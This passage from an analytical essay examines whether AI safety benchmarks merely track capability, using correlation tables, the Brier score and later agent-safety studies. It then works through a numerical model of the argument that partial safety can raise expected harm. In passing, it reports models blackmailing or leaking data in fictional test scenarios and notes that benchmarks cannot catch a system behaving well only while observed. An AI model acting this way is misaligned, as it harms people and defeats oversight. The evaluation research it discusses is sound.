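| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get round its training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
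| WMDP (biology) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A lab could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress in safety. The negative figures mean that more capable models were less safe by other measures.

Ren and colleagues showed how a benchmark can mislead in this way with the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score is the sum of two parts, and lower is better:

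Brier score = average of (P − c)<sup>2</sup> + average of P(1 − P)

where c is the model's stated confidence and P is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Suppose one model always claims 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another claims 95 per cent and is right 95 per cent of the time. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part is 0.24 for the weaker model and about 0.05 for the stronger one. The stronger model looks much better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

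A safety property can be important even when the correlation is high. Ren and colleagues suggest that if a benchmark measures something worthwhile and improves with scale, researchers may do more good by working on problems that scale won't fix. They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research and that measurement should replace it. Their data don't support such a broad conclusion, because no benchmark in the study could expose a system that behaved well only while people were watching.

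Later tests have had more mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability, as users rated it, and its tendency to avoid unsafe actions as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and had one of the worst safety scores.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. On R-Judge, where models judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe, the link to capability depended on the scoring method. Models with more general knowledge did better when the score counted both safe and unsafe records (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better when it counted only the safe records they recognised (0.16). A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score. In fictional scenarios that gave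 models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, the more capable models tended to behave worse.

With so few models, these correlations are unstable. Wang and colleagues found what looked like a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks in seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Models' accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. These studies show how a higher score on a familiar benchmark could lead an executive to sincerely believe that a model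 had become safer, though they don't show that labs mislead anyone on purpose.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that even safety measures that work can do harm. They ask the reader to imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. The three philosophers apply this to AI in four premises:

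1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

An invented example shows when the argument works, even if failure is not certain. Suppose labs build up to four generations of AI, whose failures would do harm of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the first failure ends the series. If each generation has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the expected harm is

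0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.125 × 100 + 0.0625 × 1,000 = 78

Better safety reduces the chance that each generation fails, but it also makes labs more likely to reach the fourth. Expected harm rises to 117 at a 20 per cent chance of failure, then falls to 82 at 10 per cent and about 11 at 1 per cent. Partial safety can therefore be worse than very little, though good safety is far better than either. A lab that started at a 50 per cent chance of failure would have to get below about 9 per cent before its safety work reduced expected harm.

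The result depends heavily on the first failure ending development, as the table shows.

| Chance of failure per generation | Every failure ends development | Only a failure with harm of 100 or more does | No failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78 | 306 | 556 |
| 20% | 117 | 182 | 222 |
| 10% | 82 | 101 | 111 |
| 1% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If development continues after small failures, every improvement in safety reduces the expected harm. The philosophers themselves illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Somebody who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be on the town and kill more people. They reply that an early AI disaster might make later ones less likely, and they accept that this complicates the balance.

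The assumption of a halt is more plausible than it first seems, because their definition of failure covers only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. An event of that size might well lead governments to stop AI development. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to that toll, and labs resumed most of their work within weeks. But one lab's disaster would end the series only if its competitors also stopped. If less careful developers carried on, the last column of the table would be a better guide than the first.

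In the example, partial safety increases expected harm even if developers learn from failure, as an incrementalist would expect them to. Suppose no failure ends development, but the first one teaches labs enough to cut the chance of failure to 1 per cent from then on. Expected harm is 88 if they start at 50 per cent and 122 if they start at 20 per cent, because labs that start at 50 per cent tend to have their first failure earlier, when a failure does less harm.

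If labs learn enough from tests and minor incidents to reduce the chance of failure from 20 per cent in the first generation to 10, 5 and then 1 per cent, expected harm is about 11, even when the first failure ends development. The incrementalist loop is supposed to achieve this, but the philosophers doubt that it can. They argue that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas powerful systems can do damage almost at random. If human error kept the chance of failure from falling below 10 per cent, expected harm would be 73, only slightly less than for the careless labs.

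Labs could instead limit the damage. If containment halved the harm from every failure without changing how often failures occurred, expected harm at a 20 per cent chance of failure would fall from 117 to about 59, below the 78 expected from a careless lab without containment. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne warn that such measures may also delay failures until systems are stronger. They accept that some measures both delay failures and limit the damage, just as handles on a cliff help a climber get higher and give her something to grab as she falls.

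The example also assumes that labs build all four generations unless a disaster stops them. If labs with a 20 per cent chance of failure chose to stop after the second generation, expected harm would be 1.8. That is lower than the expected harm from building all four generations with a 1 per cent chance of failure, and it doesn't require anyone to let the early systems fail.
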